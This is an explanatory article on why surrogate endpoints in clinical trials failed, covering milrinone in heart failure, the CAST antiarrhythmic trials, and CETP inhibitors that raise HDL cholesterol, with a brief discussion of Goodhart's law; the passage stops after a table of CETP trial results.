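# Failed surrogate endpoints in medicine: were the markers invalid, or did the treatments break them?

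## What a surrogate endpoint is and two ways it can mislead

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, or marker, used in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumor shrinkage instead of survival. Using a marker lets a trial finish sooner and with fewer patients, and drug regulators often accept improvement in a marker as grounds for approval. But some drugs have improved the marker while the patients who took them did worse than those who did not. One example is milrinone, a drug for heart failure.

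### Milrinone and the PROMISE trial

In heart failure the heart pumps too little blood, leaving patients breathless and unable to exert themselves. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, by the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets (1996), reports that 20% to 40% of patients with the severe form die each year. Patients whose hearts pump more blood per minute (a higher cardiac output) and who can exercise longer tend to live longer, so a drug that improved both seemed promising.

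Milrinone makes the heart muscle contract harder by blocking an enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, a signaling molecule inside cells. The extra cyclic AMP lets more calcium into the muscle cell, and calcium drives the contraction (Tariq and Aronow, 2015, *Use of Inotropic Agents in Treatment of Systolic Heart Failure*). The drug also widens blood vessels.

Early studies of milrinone gave encouraging results but also some warnings. DiBianco, Shabetai and colleagues (1989), in *A Comparison of Oral Milrinone, Digoxin, and Their Combination*, randomly assigned 230 patients to milrinone, the older drug digoxin, both, or placebo for 12 weeks. Milrinone lengthened treadmill time by 82 seconds compared with placebo, and fewer patients on it had an episode of worsening heart failure (34% against 47%). But abnormal rhythms of the heart's main chambers became more frequent in 18% of patients who received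 milrinone, against 4% of those who did not. Deaths were also more common with milrinone, although the difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for the fact that sicker patients had, by chance, been assigned to it. An earlier study by Baim, Colucci and colleagues, *Survival of patients with severe congestive heart failure treated with oral milrinone*, found that about half of the patients had improved by at least one grade of symptoms after a month, and estimated that 63% were dead within a year. The study had no control group, so it could not show how many of those deaths were due to the drug rather than the disease.

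Other drugs that stimulate the heart had done long-term harm, and the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) concern about this led to a trial of milrinone with death as the endpoint, the Prospective Randomized Milrinone Survival Evaluation (PROMISE). *Effect of oral milrinone on mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (Packer, Carver and colleagues, 1991) reports that 561 patients received milrinone and 527 a placebo, on top of standard treatment, at 119 centers in the United States and Canada. The trial was stopped five months early, by which time 168 patients on milrinone (30%) and 127 on placebo (24%) had died. Fleming and DeMets quote the same result as 29% against 23%.

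Packer and colleagues reported that milrinone increased mortality by 28% (95% confidence interval 1% to 61%), so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The increase was largest, 53%, in the patients with the most severe symptoms. In PROMISE, milrinone also failed to improve symptoms or what patients were able to do, the benefit that had recommended the drug. The remaining evidence in its favor is mainly its effect on blood flow.

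### Markers, outcomes and why trials use markers

U.S. regulators now use the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), which defines a clinical outcome as one that describes how an individual "feels, functions or survives". A surrogate endpoint is a substitute for measuring such an outcome directly. It is not itself the benefit, but researchers expect it to predict the benefit. Cardiac output is a clear example, because patients do not feel it directly. Exercise tolerance is harder to classify, because being able to walk further is valuable in itself. The working group therefore lists it as an "intermediate clinical endpoint", an outcome that comes early and may also predict survival. Milrinone's failure thus involved both a pure marker and a measure that was partly a goal.

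Researchers most often use a marker to save time. Strokes and deaths may take years to accumulate, whereas a drug's effect on blood pressure shows within a short trial. Reducing the number of patients matters as much when the outcome is rare. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of finasteride, a drug that researchers hoped would prevent prostate cancer. To detect an effect on symptomatic cancer or death, the trial might have needed more than 50,000 men. Counting cancers that a biopsy revealed within seven years cut that number to about a third. But it also changed what the trial measured, because about 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms and fewer than 3% develop a fatal one. A drug could prevent many of the harmless cancers without saving any lives.

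Sometimes the reason is ethical, because doctors may be unwilling to run a trial that waits for deaths. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* gives this reason alongside the long wait, and reports that 45% of the new drugs the agency approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on a surrogate endpoint. The agency distinguishes validated markers, for which trials have shown that moving the marker predicts a benefit, from markers that are only "reasonably likely" to predict one. The second kind can support a faster, provisional approval while the manufacturer gathers more data. The FDA's public table of markers it has accepted or would accept has more than 200 entries, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points out that the table doesn't show how strong the evidence is for each.

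### Correlation and the effect of a treatment

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A diagram shows why, with each arrow representing a causal influence.

```
     +------------- c --------------+
     |                              v
  disease --a--> marker --b--> clinical outcome
                    ^                 ^
                    d                 e
                    |                 |
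                    +--- treatment ---+
```

The disease changes the marker, and it also affects the outcome by routes that bypass the marker. The marker may itself affect the outcome. In untreated patients the marker and the outcome will correlate even if the marker has no such effect, because the disease affects both. Observing patients, however many, does not by itself show whether the marker affects the outcome.

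A treatment adds two arrows. It moves the marker (d), and it may act on the outcome without going through the marker (e). If the effects are roughly proportional and add up, then

effect of the treatment on the outcome = d × b + e.

A trial that records only the marker measures d. Interpreting d as a health benefit requires assuming that b is real and large enough to matter, and that e is negligible or favorable. The correlation that led researchers to choose the marker doesn't guarantee either assumption.

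A trial that records deaths measures a drug's net effect on survival, which is what patients need to know, but not the separate effects that produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stronger pumping prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients and a drug's other effects cause 8. The trial will show 6 extra deaths per 100, about the gap in PROMISE. It will show the same 6 if stronger pumping does nothing and the other effects cause 6. Fleming said in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) that researchers can only assess the net effect. Even a drug whose benefit exactly matches the prediction from its marker might combine an unrecognized benefit with an unrecognized harm.

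The same talk includes an example of a correlation that wrongly predicted a treatment's effect. Patients with end-stage kidney disease have too few red blood cells, and the drug epoetin partly corrects this by stimulating the body to make more. Researchers compared the standard dose with a higher dose meant to raise the hematocrit, the percentage of the blood that consists of red cells, to normal. Within each group, patients whose hematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised the hematocrit by nearly 10 points, so the death rate should have fallen by at least 25%, but it rose by 30%. Fleming attributed the extra deaths partly to blood clots.

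This pattern is called the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the marker, and better marker values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A marker can also be useless when the drug does no outright harm. Fleming and DeMets cite an earlier review by Fleming of 16 large AIDS drug trials that measured the CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. The count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which the drug delayed AIDS or death, and in 6 of the 8 in which it did not. So although patients with more CD4 cells do fare better, a rise in the count was almost no help in telling which drugs worked.

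### Four reasons for failure

Fleming and DeMets sorted the failures into four causal diagrams, each of which corresponds to a change in the arrows above.

In the first, the marker is a by-product of the disease and lies off the causal path, so arrow b does not exist. Fleming's example is mother-to-child transmission of HIV. Mothers with higher CD4 counts are much less likely to infect their infants, but raising the count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy does not change transmission. Such a marker can still be excellent for diagnosis or for telling patients what to expect, because those uses need only a correlation.

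A marker may also lie on one of several paths from disease to outcome while the treatment acts on that path alone. Arrow b is real, but much of the damage occurs through c, which the treatment does not affect. The benefit is then smaller than the correlation suggests, or too small to notice. Fleming raised this worry about a plan to test drugs against vancomycin-resistant enterococci, gut bacteria that can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. The marker was to be clearance of the bacteria from the gut, but they also live on the skin, which the marker does not measure.

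Conversely, a treatment can help patients without changing the marker if it works by another path. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that engulf bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers planned to judge interferon-gamma, a possible treatment, by whether it restored the killing, partly to avoid giving sick children placebo injections three times a week for a long time. Before the trial began, they redesigned it to count serious infections instead. The drug cut these by 70% but had no detectable effect on the killing of bacteria, so under the original plan it would probably have appeared not to work.

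Fourth, the treatment may have an off-target effect, one unrelated to the disease process. This is arrow e, and it can be harmful or helpful. Fleming and DeMets thought it was usually the most plausible explanation when a marker fails. It is also the hardest to anticipate, because it can't be predicted from knowledge of the disease. In his talk, Fleming put milrinone in this category, together with flosequinan, a drug that widens blood vessels. Flosequinan improved exercise tolerance in heart failure, and the FDA approved it on condition that the manufacturer complete a survival trial. The risk of death in that trial was 1.43 times as high on the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

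These assignments are less certain than the diagrams make them look. Fleming and DeMets called their own table of causes speculation, and they marked more than one diagram as plausible for milrinone. Even if a marker passes all four tests, lying on the only path and carrying the treatment's whole effect, the change in it may be too small or too brief to help anyone. Formal criteria for validating a marker exist, but they require much more data than a single trial usually provides.

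### Goodhart's law

In other fields, too, a measurement can stop meaning what it did once people act on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. People who write about this problem now call the measurement a proxy and the thing wanted the goal. In medicine, the surrogate endpoint is the proxy and the clinical outcome is the goal.

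The law as Goodhart phrased it does not explain why the regularity collapses. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017):

- Regressional: choosing the cases with the highest proxy also favors cases in which the proxy overstates the goal.
- Extremal: the correlation held over ordinary values, and optimization pushes the proxy beyond them.
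- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the goal does not follow.
- Adversarial: other people learn which proxy is in use and bend it to their own ends.

The causal type most closely resembles the failures in medicine, and it has two definitions. Garrabrant's original definition covers cases where the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal. Instead, the goal causes the proxy or a third factor causes both, so raising the proxy by a route that does not involve the goal does not change the goal. His example is a person who notices that tall people are good at basketball and takes up basketball to grow taller. The causal link this person relied on never existed, so playing basketball did not break it.

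Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, defined causal Goodhart differently, as a case where the causal path between proxy and goal is indirect and the intervention itself changes the relation between them. They imagine a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. Even if the model is perfectly accurate, enough windmills in one place slow the wind, and the old relation stops holding. They stress that this can happen to someone who understands the causes correctly, and that a drastic intervention can do worse than a moderate one. They also divide the type into subtypes by where the intervention acts. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced their article, repeats the 2017 wording, so "causal Goodhart" can have either meaning.

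### Never valid, or broken by the treatment?

The two definitions correspond to two explanations for why a marker failed. The first is that the marker was an invalid proxy, one that correlated with the outcome even though no ordinary way of changing it would have changed the outcome. Trialists should then drop it for all drugs. The second is that the marker did track the outcome, and still would under some treatments, but this treatment changed it in a way that broke the connection. Trialists can then try the marker with another drug, but only within its context of use, meaning the disease, the patients and the class of treatments for which researchers have shown that it predicts the outcome.

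Off-target harm fits neither definition neatly. Improving the marker may still help patients while the drug does more harm in other ways. Someone looking only at the marker and the deaths would see the same pattern as in the other two cases, with the marker improving while more patients died.

Milrinone shows how hard it can be to tell an invalid marker from one that a treatment broke. Some treatments that improve cardiac output or related measures do lengthen life. Fleming and DeMets cite trials of enalapril and captopril, which relax blood vessels. These trials are some evidence that the marker works under some drugs and fails under others, but the two drugs may save lives by a separate route, in which case their success doesn't support the marker. Packer and colleagues called the mechanism of milrinone's harm unknown. Tariq and Aronow point to the extra calcium that strengthens each beat,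 which also makes the heart use more oxygen and brings a risk of dangerous rhythms. If they are right, the harm comes from how milrinone raised cardiac output, and a drug that raised it without the extra calcium might avoid that harm. A library summary of the PROMISE report instead suggests that the low cyclic AMP of a failing heart may be a protective adaptation. In that case, forcing the heart to work harder would itself be a mistake, and cardiac output would be a poor target for other drugs too.

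Later practice has not settled the question. After PROMISE, doctors largely gave up milrinone outside acute care, but some, mostly in the United States, now give it by continuous infusion at home to patients waiting for a transplant or without other options. *Home Inotropes in Advanced Heart Failure* (Manca, Matassini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drug disturbs the heart's rhythm less in recent patients, many of whom also take beta-blockers, which PROMISE excluded. If so, part of the harm depended on what else the patients were taking. But the recent evidence comes mostly from series of patients without a randomized comparison, as did the evidence that first made milrinone look promising.

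## Arrhythmia drugs after a heart attack

In 1987 the U.S. government began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. CAST tested its marker, extra heartbeats, more directly than PROMISE tested its own, because in its first phase it randomized patients only after one of the drugs had reduced them.

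### Extra beats as a warning sign

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle. Many survivors then have ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, ahead of the normal rhythm. Patients often don't notice them, but Fleming and DeMets report that ventricular arrhythmia, the general name for abnormal rhythms in these chambers, is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, particularly sudden death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991), the trial's main report, gives the fourfold figure for patients with more than 10 extra beats an hour.

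Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial written soon after the first results, adds that the beats predicted death independently of the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each contraction. So they were more than a sign of weak pumping, but they could still be a sign of something else that kills, such as scarred muscle or a poor blood supply.

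Sudden death after a heart attack often comes from ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping. An extra beat at a bad moment could set this off, so doctors also had a plausible reason to expect that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

By the late 1980s two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats well. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones with symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Doctors also prescribed them for extra beats that were doing no evident harm. Maloney wrote that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' tendency to cause arrhythmias. When the trial's first results came out, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two. Fleming and DeMets give the same number as a yearly figure for these two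 drugs and moricizine, and describe all three as approved, but moricizine was still investigational in 1989.

No trial had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives. Earlier studies of antiarrhythmic drugs had not shown a long-term reduction in sudden death, although Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*, a physicians' summary of the trial, describes those of the 1970s and 1980s as too small to be conclusive. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from the first half of the 1980s had also linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, especially in patients who already had heart disease. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and senior official at the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors still thought it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo, because they thought the drugs obviously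 worked.

### A run-in that only responders could pass

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which sponsored the trial, first ran a pilot study in about 500 patients to see whether drugs could suppress the beats safely. CAST opened in June 1987 at 27 centers, with a planned enrollment of 4,400, according to Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

To enter CAST, a patient needed at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor. *Preliminary report* (1989), which first reported the results, and the sponsor's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, both give this threshold. Fleming and DeMets say 10, perhaps because they carried over the cutoff from the earlier research on risk. Some of CAST's patients had fewer extra beats than the people in whom researchers had found the fourfold risk, so the trial's designers were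 assuming that the relation held somewhat below the range researchers had studied.

Patients also had to be between six days and two years past their heart attack. Their ejection fraction could be no higher than 55% in the first 90 days after the attack and 40% after that. The trial excluded anyone whose arrhythmia caused severe symptoms, which limited it to the people for whom the benefit of treatment was least certain.

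Before randomization, each patient went through a run-in on one of the trial drugs. Doctor and patient both knew which drug it was, and the doctor could try another dose or drug if the first did not work. To pass, a patient had to tolerate a drug and have at least an 80% fall in extra heartbeats and a 90% fall in short runs of rapid ones. By March 30, 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in and 1,727 (75%) had passed. The trial then randomly assigned those who passed to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

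Under this design, patients entered the trial only if the drugs had suppressed their arrhythmia, so a lack of benefit could not be blamed on a failure to suppress it. In terms of the earlier diagram, arrow d, the effect of the treatment on the marker, was large for everyone in the trial. The run-in could not guarantee that suppression would last for months, but it favored the drugs by excluding patients whose arrhythmia did not respond and those who could not tolerate treatment.

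### The deaths

In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. Echt and colleagues later published the final death count for 1,498 patients, followed for an average of 10 months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
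|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Wiki Journal Club gives the relative risk as 2.38 for death from any cause (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.57) and 2.64 for arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest (1.60 to 4.36). Even at the lower end of the interval, the drugs raised the risk of death by more than half. This is a much firmer result than milrinone's 28% increase, whose interval came close to zero.

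Later accounts often quote larger ratios, 2.5 for death and 3.6 for arrhythmic events, which come from the interim data in *Preliminary report*. Fleming and DeMets quote 33 and 9 "sudden deaths" from the same stage, but these counts include some people who survived cardiac arrest. The final figures are better to use, although they don't change the conclusion.

Patients on the drugs did not have more heart attacks, angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), fainting or non-fatal arrhythmias than patients on placebo. The two groups had similar numbers of bad events, but patients on the drugs were more likely to die. Most of the extra deaths from heart causes other than arrhythmia followed a new heart attack in which the heart could no longer pump enough blood (11 deaths on the drugs and 3 on placebo).

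Moricizine had not shown clear harm by 1989, so the investigators continued testing only that drug in a redesigned trial called CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the redesign. The investigators sought patients at higher risk, with weaker hearts and a heart attack within the past 90 days. They also allowed doctors to give a higher dose and added a placebo group to the run-in period.

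That last change exposed a danger that the first phase could not detect. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 who received a placebo or no treatment. In the first phase, every patient took a drug during the run-in, so there was no untreated group to compare early deaths with. CAST may therefore understate the danger of encainide and flecainide to patients just starting them.

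The investigators stopped CAST-II early because of these deaths and because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest due to arrhythmia, compared with 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators concluded that suppressing the beats with moricizine is "not only ineffective but also harmful", as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). The evidence for harm comes from the first two weeks. After that, the marker improved without any visible gain in survival.

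### How a drug that stops extra beats can start a fatal rhythm

A heart muscle cell fires when sodium ions rush into it through channels in its membrane, and the current sets off the next cell. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine block these channels. This makes it harder for stray beats to start and spread, but it also slows normal impulses.

Slow impulses are dangerous because of re-entry, in which an impulse travels around a loop of tissue, for example around a scar, and returns to where it began. If the cells there have recovered from the first firing, the impulse excites them again and keeps circling, and the ventricles race. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, set out the condition for this in terms of the impulse's wavelength, the length of tissue that is still recovering behind it:

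wavelength = conduction speed × recovery time.

Re-entry needs a loop longer than the wavelength, because in a shorter loop the impulse runs into cells that cannot yet fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an impulse travels at 50 cm per second and cells recover in 0.25 seconds. The wavelength is then 12.5 cm, so an 8 cm loop around a scar cannot sustain the rhythm. If a drug slows the impulse to 20 cm per second without changing the recovery time, the wavelength falls to 5 cm and the same loop can sustain a dangerous rhythm.

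On this account, the drugs suppressed extra beats, a possible trigger of fatal rhythms, but made the heart muscle better able to sustain a fatal rhythm once something else triggered it. Lane and Tinker call this mechanism a proposal and say that a later shortage of blood to the heart and a build-up of the drug may also have contributed. Echt and colleagues described the mechanism as unknown.

Several findings point to ischemia, a shortage of blood in muscle that is still alive, as the other half of the explanation. In *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) reanalyzed CAST's data and proposed that the drugs made otherwise survivable episodes of ischemia fatal. This would explain why the drug and placebo groups had similar numbers of heart attacks but different numbers of deaths.

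Differences between types of heart attack give some evidence that scars alone don't explain the drugs' harm. A heart attack that leaves a Q wave on the electrocardiogram has usually destroyed a larger area of muscle, while one without a Q wave tends to leave more muscle alive but at risk. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*, a Spanish registry study, cites a CAST analysis in which encainide or flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after a heart attack without a Q wave, and by 1.7 after one with it. If scars alone explained the harm, the relative increase should have been larger after heart attacks with a Q wave. But the analysis had only 26 placebo deaths, split between subgroups, so the 8.7 is imprecise.

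Animal experiments support this. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, the drug provoked ventricular arrhythmias in 31% of healthy dogs, 55% of dogs with acute ischemia and 79% of dogs with an earlier heart attack. In dogs with acute ischemia, the arrhythmias occurred at concentrations that patients normally reach and were generally ventricular fibrillation. In dogs whose heart attack had healed, they required concentrations about 20 times higher and were usually fast but more organized. *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Packer, Munger and colleagues, 1997) reviews other animal work in which flecainide disturbed conduction in persistently ischemic muscle and lengthened the period during which a stray impulse could start a re-entrant rhythm.

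### Were the extra beats ever worth suppressing?

Even if this mechanism is right, it explains only the harm. As with milrinone, the death count reflects only the net effect, so it does not show whether removing the extra beats did any good. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described the result of any such trial as a balance between the arrhythmias a drug prevents and those it causes. Separating the two requires evidence beyond the comparison of drug and placebo.

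Part of that evidence comes from the run-in. CAST's investigators later compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests. Adjusting for differences such as earlier heart failure and ejection fraction narrowed the gap to 34%. *Prediction of cardiac death in patients with a very low ejection fraction* found that ease of suppression also helped to predict death in patients with very weak hearts.

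Patients whose marker responded well did live longer, and a doctor following them without a placebo group would have credited the drug. Yet the randomized comparison shows that the same drugs were killing some of the people who responded to them. How easily the beats can be suppressed seems to indicate how healthy the heart already is, which fits the view that the beats are a by-product of damage. It doesn't prove that view, because suppression might also do more good in hearts whose beats are easy to suppress. But it does mean that the better survival of responders can't be used as evidence for treatment. It may also help explain why only 3.9% of CAST's placebo patients died in their first year, a low rate compared with earlier studies, according to *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991), since the run-in had already excluded many of the patients at highest risk.

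Beta-blockers, which dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart, save lives after a heart attack. Before CAST, nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias, but their success was one reason to take the marker seriously. Maloney wrote that the improvement in survival was apparently unrelated to how much the drugs suppressed extra beats. If so, beta-blockers save lives in some other way, and their success is not evidence for or against the marker.

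Other drugs also improved heart rhythm but were associated with more deaths. Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis of lidocaine trials in which the risk of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, fell by a third and the death rate rose by a third. In six trials of quinidine for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, half of the treated patients still had a normal rhythm after a year, compared with a quarter of the others. However, 2.9% of the treated patients died, compared with 0.8% of the others. These results make it unlikely that encainide and flecainide were isolated exceptions. But lidocaine and quinidine also block sodium channels, so the results leave open whether the problem was the marker or this way of changing it.

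D-sotalol instead blocks potassium channels. This lengthens the recovery time and therefore the wavelength, which should make re-entry harder. Researchers gave it or a placebo to patients with a past heart attack and an ejection fraction below 40%, and stopped the trial early when 5.0% had died on the drug against 3.1% on placebo (relative risk 1.65). Lane and Tinker point out that doctors raised the dose as long as the QT interval, the time the ventricles take to fire and recover, stayed within limits looser than any modern trial would allow. A long QT interval can cause a fatal rhythm called torsade de pointes.

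The trial rules out one explanation of CAST, that only drugs that slow conduction do harm. It provides less evidence about suppressing extra beats, because doctors set the dose by the patient's tolerance and QT interval and did not require the drug to suppress any. The investigators presumed that arrhythmia caused the additional deaths, but Lane and Tinker doubt that the data justify this.

A better test would use a drug that suppresses the extra beats without encainide's dangers. Amiodarone comes closest, although it was considered too toxic for CAST, according to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*. In a 1995 trial, researchers gave amiodarone or a placebo to 674 patients with heart failure and at least 10 extra beats an hour. The drug suppressed the beats, but patients did not live longer overall. In trials after a heart attack, it reduced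 deaths from arrhythmia without clearly reducing deaths from all causes.

The extra beats were therefore probably not protective, and suppressing them is probably not dangerous in itself. It is harder to tell whether suppression helps, because amiodarone could prevent fatal rhythms in several ways unrelated to the extra beats. It acts on sodium, potassium and calcium channels and blocks the same receptors as beta-blockers. But if suppressing the beats reduced deaths as much as the fourfold risk suggested, a drug that suppressed them without the harm seen in CAST should have clearly improved survival.

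An implantable defibrillator detects a fatal rhythm and stops it with an electric shock, but does not prevent extra beats, so trials of the device test a different step between extra beats and death. *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) reports a trial in 196 patients with a past heart attack, a weak heart and short runs of ventricular tachycardia, a group in which about 30% die within two years. Those who received the device lived longer than those on conventional medical treatment. In a later trial of similar patients, doctors used electrical testing of the heart to choose the treatment. Arrhythmic deaths were less common only when that treatment included a defibrillator, and antiarrhythmic drugs appeared to give no benefit.

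These trials confirm that arrhythmias were killing patients and that interrupting them saves lives, as doctors had believed. Doctors had much less reason to believe that extra beats trigger fatal arrhythmias often enough for suppressing the beats to prevent those arrhythmias. Abnormal beats still helped to identify the patients who would gain most from a defibrillator.

### How far the result extends

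Encainide and moricizine are no longer sold. Flecainide is still sold, with a warning against its use after a heart attack, and doctors mostly reserve it for patients whose hearts are otherwise normal. A timeline in a National Academies report lists CAST as the first study to test a surrogate endpoint and find that patients did worse even though treatment improved the marker. According to the timeline, within a few years cardiologists rarely relied on surrogates, and large trials that counted deaths and other clinical outcomes became the norm. Researchers in other fields, who lacked the money for such trials, kept arguing for the use of markers.

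Some cardiologists now think that their colleagues have applied CAST's results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that guidelines have extended the ban, without direct evidence, from the patients CAST enrolled to people with almost any structural abnormality of the heart, such as thickened muscle. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide* adds that guidelines have also extended the ban to propafenone, a related drug that CAST did not test. It points out that only 19% of CAST's patients had had a narrowed artery reopened with a catheter, and another 19% had had bypass surgery. Beta-blocker use was also low, at 20% to 30% according to Lane and Tinker.

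If the deaths came from the combination of slowed conduction and ischemic muscle, patients with a better blood supply to the heart might be at less risk. One trial of propafenone for atrial fibrillation included people with a past heart attack, but none with unstable angina, and found no increase in deaths. This is modest support because the trial studied a different condition. Even a lower risk of harm would not show that suppressing extra beats after a heart attack benefits patients.

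## Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol

After CAST, cardiologists had good reason to distrust a drug that only improved a risk marker. Drug companies still spent heavily over the next two decades on raising high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol. The evidence for HDL as a marker looked better than the evidence for extra heartbeats had. Researchers had linked higher HDL to fewer heart attacks in many populations, and statin trials had already shown that lowering a different kind of cholesterol, LDL, saves lives.

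### HDL, LDL and heart attacks

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so the body packs it into particles of fat and protein called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol to the tissues. Some enter artery walls, where the cholesterol builds up in plaques that can narrow the artery or burst and cause a heart attack. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles pick up surplus cholesterol from cells, including cells in plaques, and help return it to the liver for excretion, a process called reverse cholesterol transport. Giammanco, Noto and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond*, add that HDL reduces inflammation and protects the lining of blood vessels.

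A standard blood test measures how much cholesterol the HDL particles contain. It does not count the particles or show how well they work.

In 1976 the Framingham Heart Study, which follows residents of a Massachusetts town, reported that people with low HDL cholesterol died more often of cardiovascular disease. Many later studies agreed. *Effect of HDL-Raising Drugs on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Kaur, Pandey et al., 2014) reports that each additional 1 mg/dl (milligram per deciliter of blood) is associated with a 2% to 3% lower risk of cardiovascular disease. At that rate, someone with an HDL of 60 mg/dl would have between a third and nearly a half less risk than someone with 40.

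Exercise and weight loss raise HDL cholesterol, but they also improve other risk factors, so their benefits cannot show that HDL itself protects people.

The evidence for LDL was different because researchers had lowered it in trials and then counted heart attacks. The usual estimate is that each LDL reduction of about 39 mg/dl lowers cardiovascular risk by about 22% (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*). The cardiologist Kausik Ray said in an interview that lowering LDL by five different pathways had produced cardiovascular benefits (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). When drugs that work in different ways all help, the benefit is less likely to come from a separate effect of each drug. There was no such evidence for HDL when the first large trials of HDL-raising drugs began.

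### Blocking CETP

The most powerful HDL-raising drugs block cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP). This protein moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and very-low-density lipoprotein (VLDL), and moves triglycerides, another kind of fat, in the opposite direction (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019, *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*). Blocking the exchange keeps cholesterol in HDL, so the HDL level rises. The stronger drugs also lower LDL.

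Interest in blocking CETP grew after researchers in Japan described people who had no measurable CETP because of inherited mutations. They had very high HDL and somewhat lower LDL, and the first families studied showed no early artery disease. Blocking the protein also reduced plaque in rabbits.

Some of the human evidence was less encouraging. Giammanco and colleagues describe a study of 3,469 men of Japanese descent in Honolulu. Among those with HDL of about 40 to 60 mg/dl, men with one mutated copy of the CETP gene had more heart disease than men without the mutation.

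Four CETP inhibitors reached large trials that counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The figures below come from Armitage and colleagues and from Chang, Laffin and colleagues (2024), in *Obicetrapib*. The last column shows how often the trial's main outcome occurred on the drug relative to placebo, so a ratio above 1 means more events on the drug. The main outcome combined events such as heart attack and coronary death.

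| Trial and drug | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Relative rate of main outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUMINATE, torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| dal-OUTCOMES, dalcetrapib | 15,871 | about +25% | none | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| ACCELERATE, evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | −37%, more likely −19% | 1.01 (0.92–1.11) |
| REVEAL, anacetrapib | over 30,000 | +102% | −41%, or −17% by the reference method | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

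The drugs that raised HDL more were not consistently more dangerous. Torcetrapib's harm and the next two drugs' lack of benefit need separate explanations.

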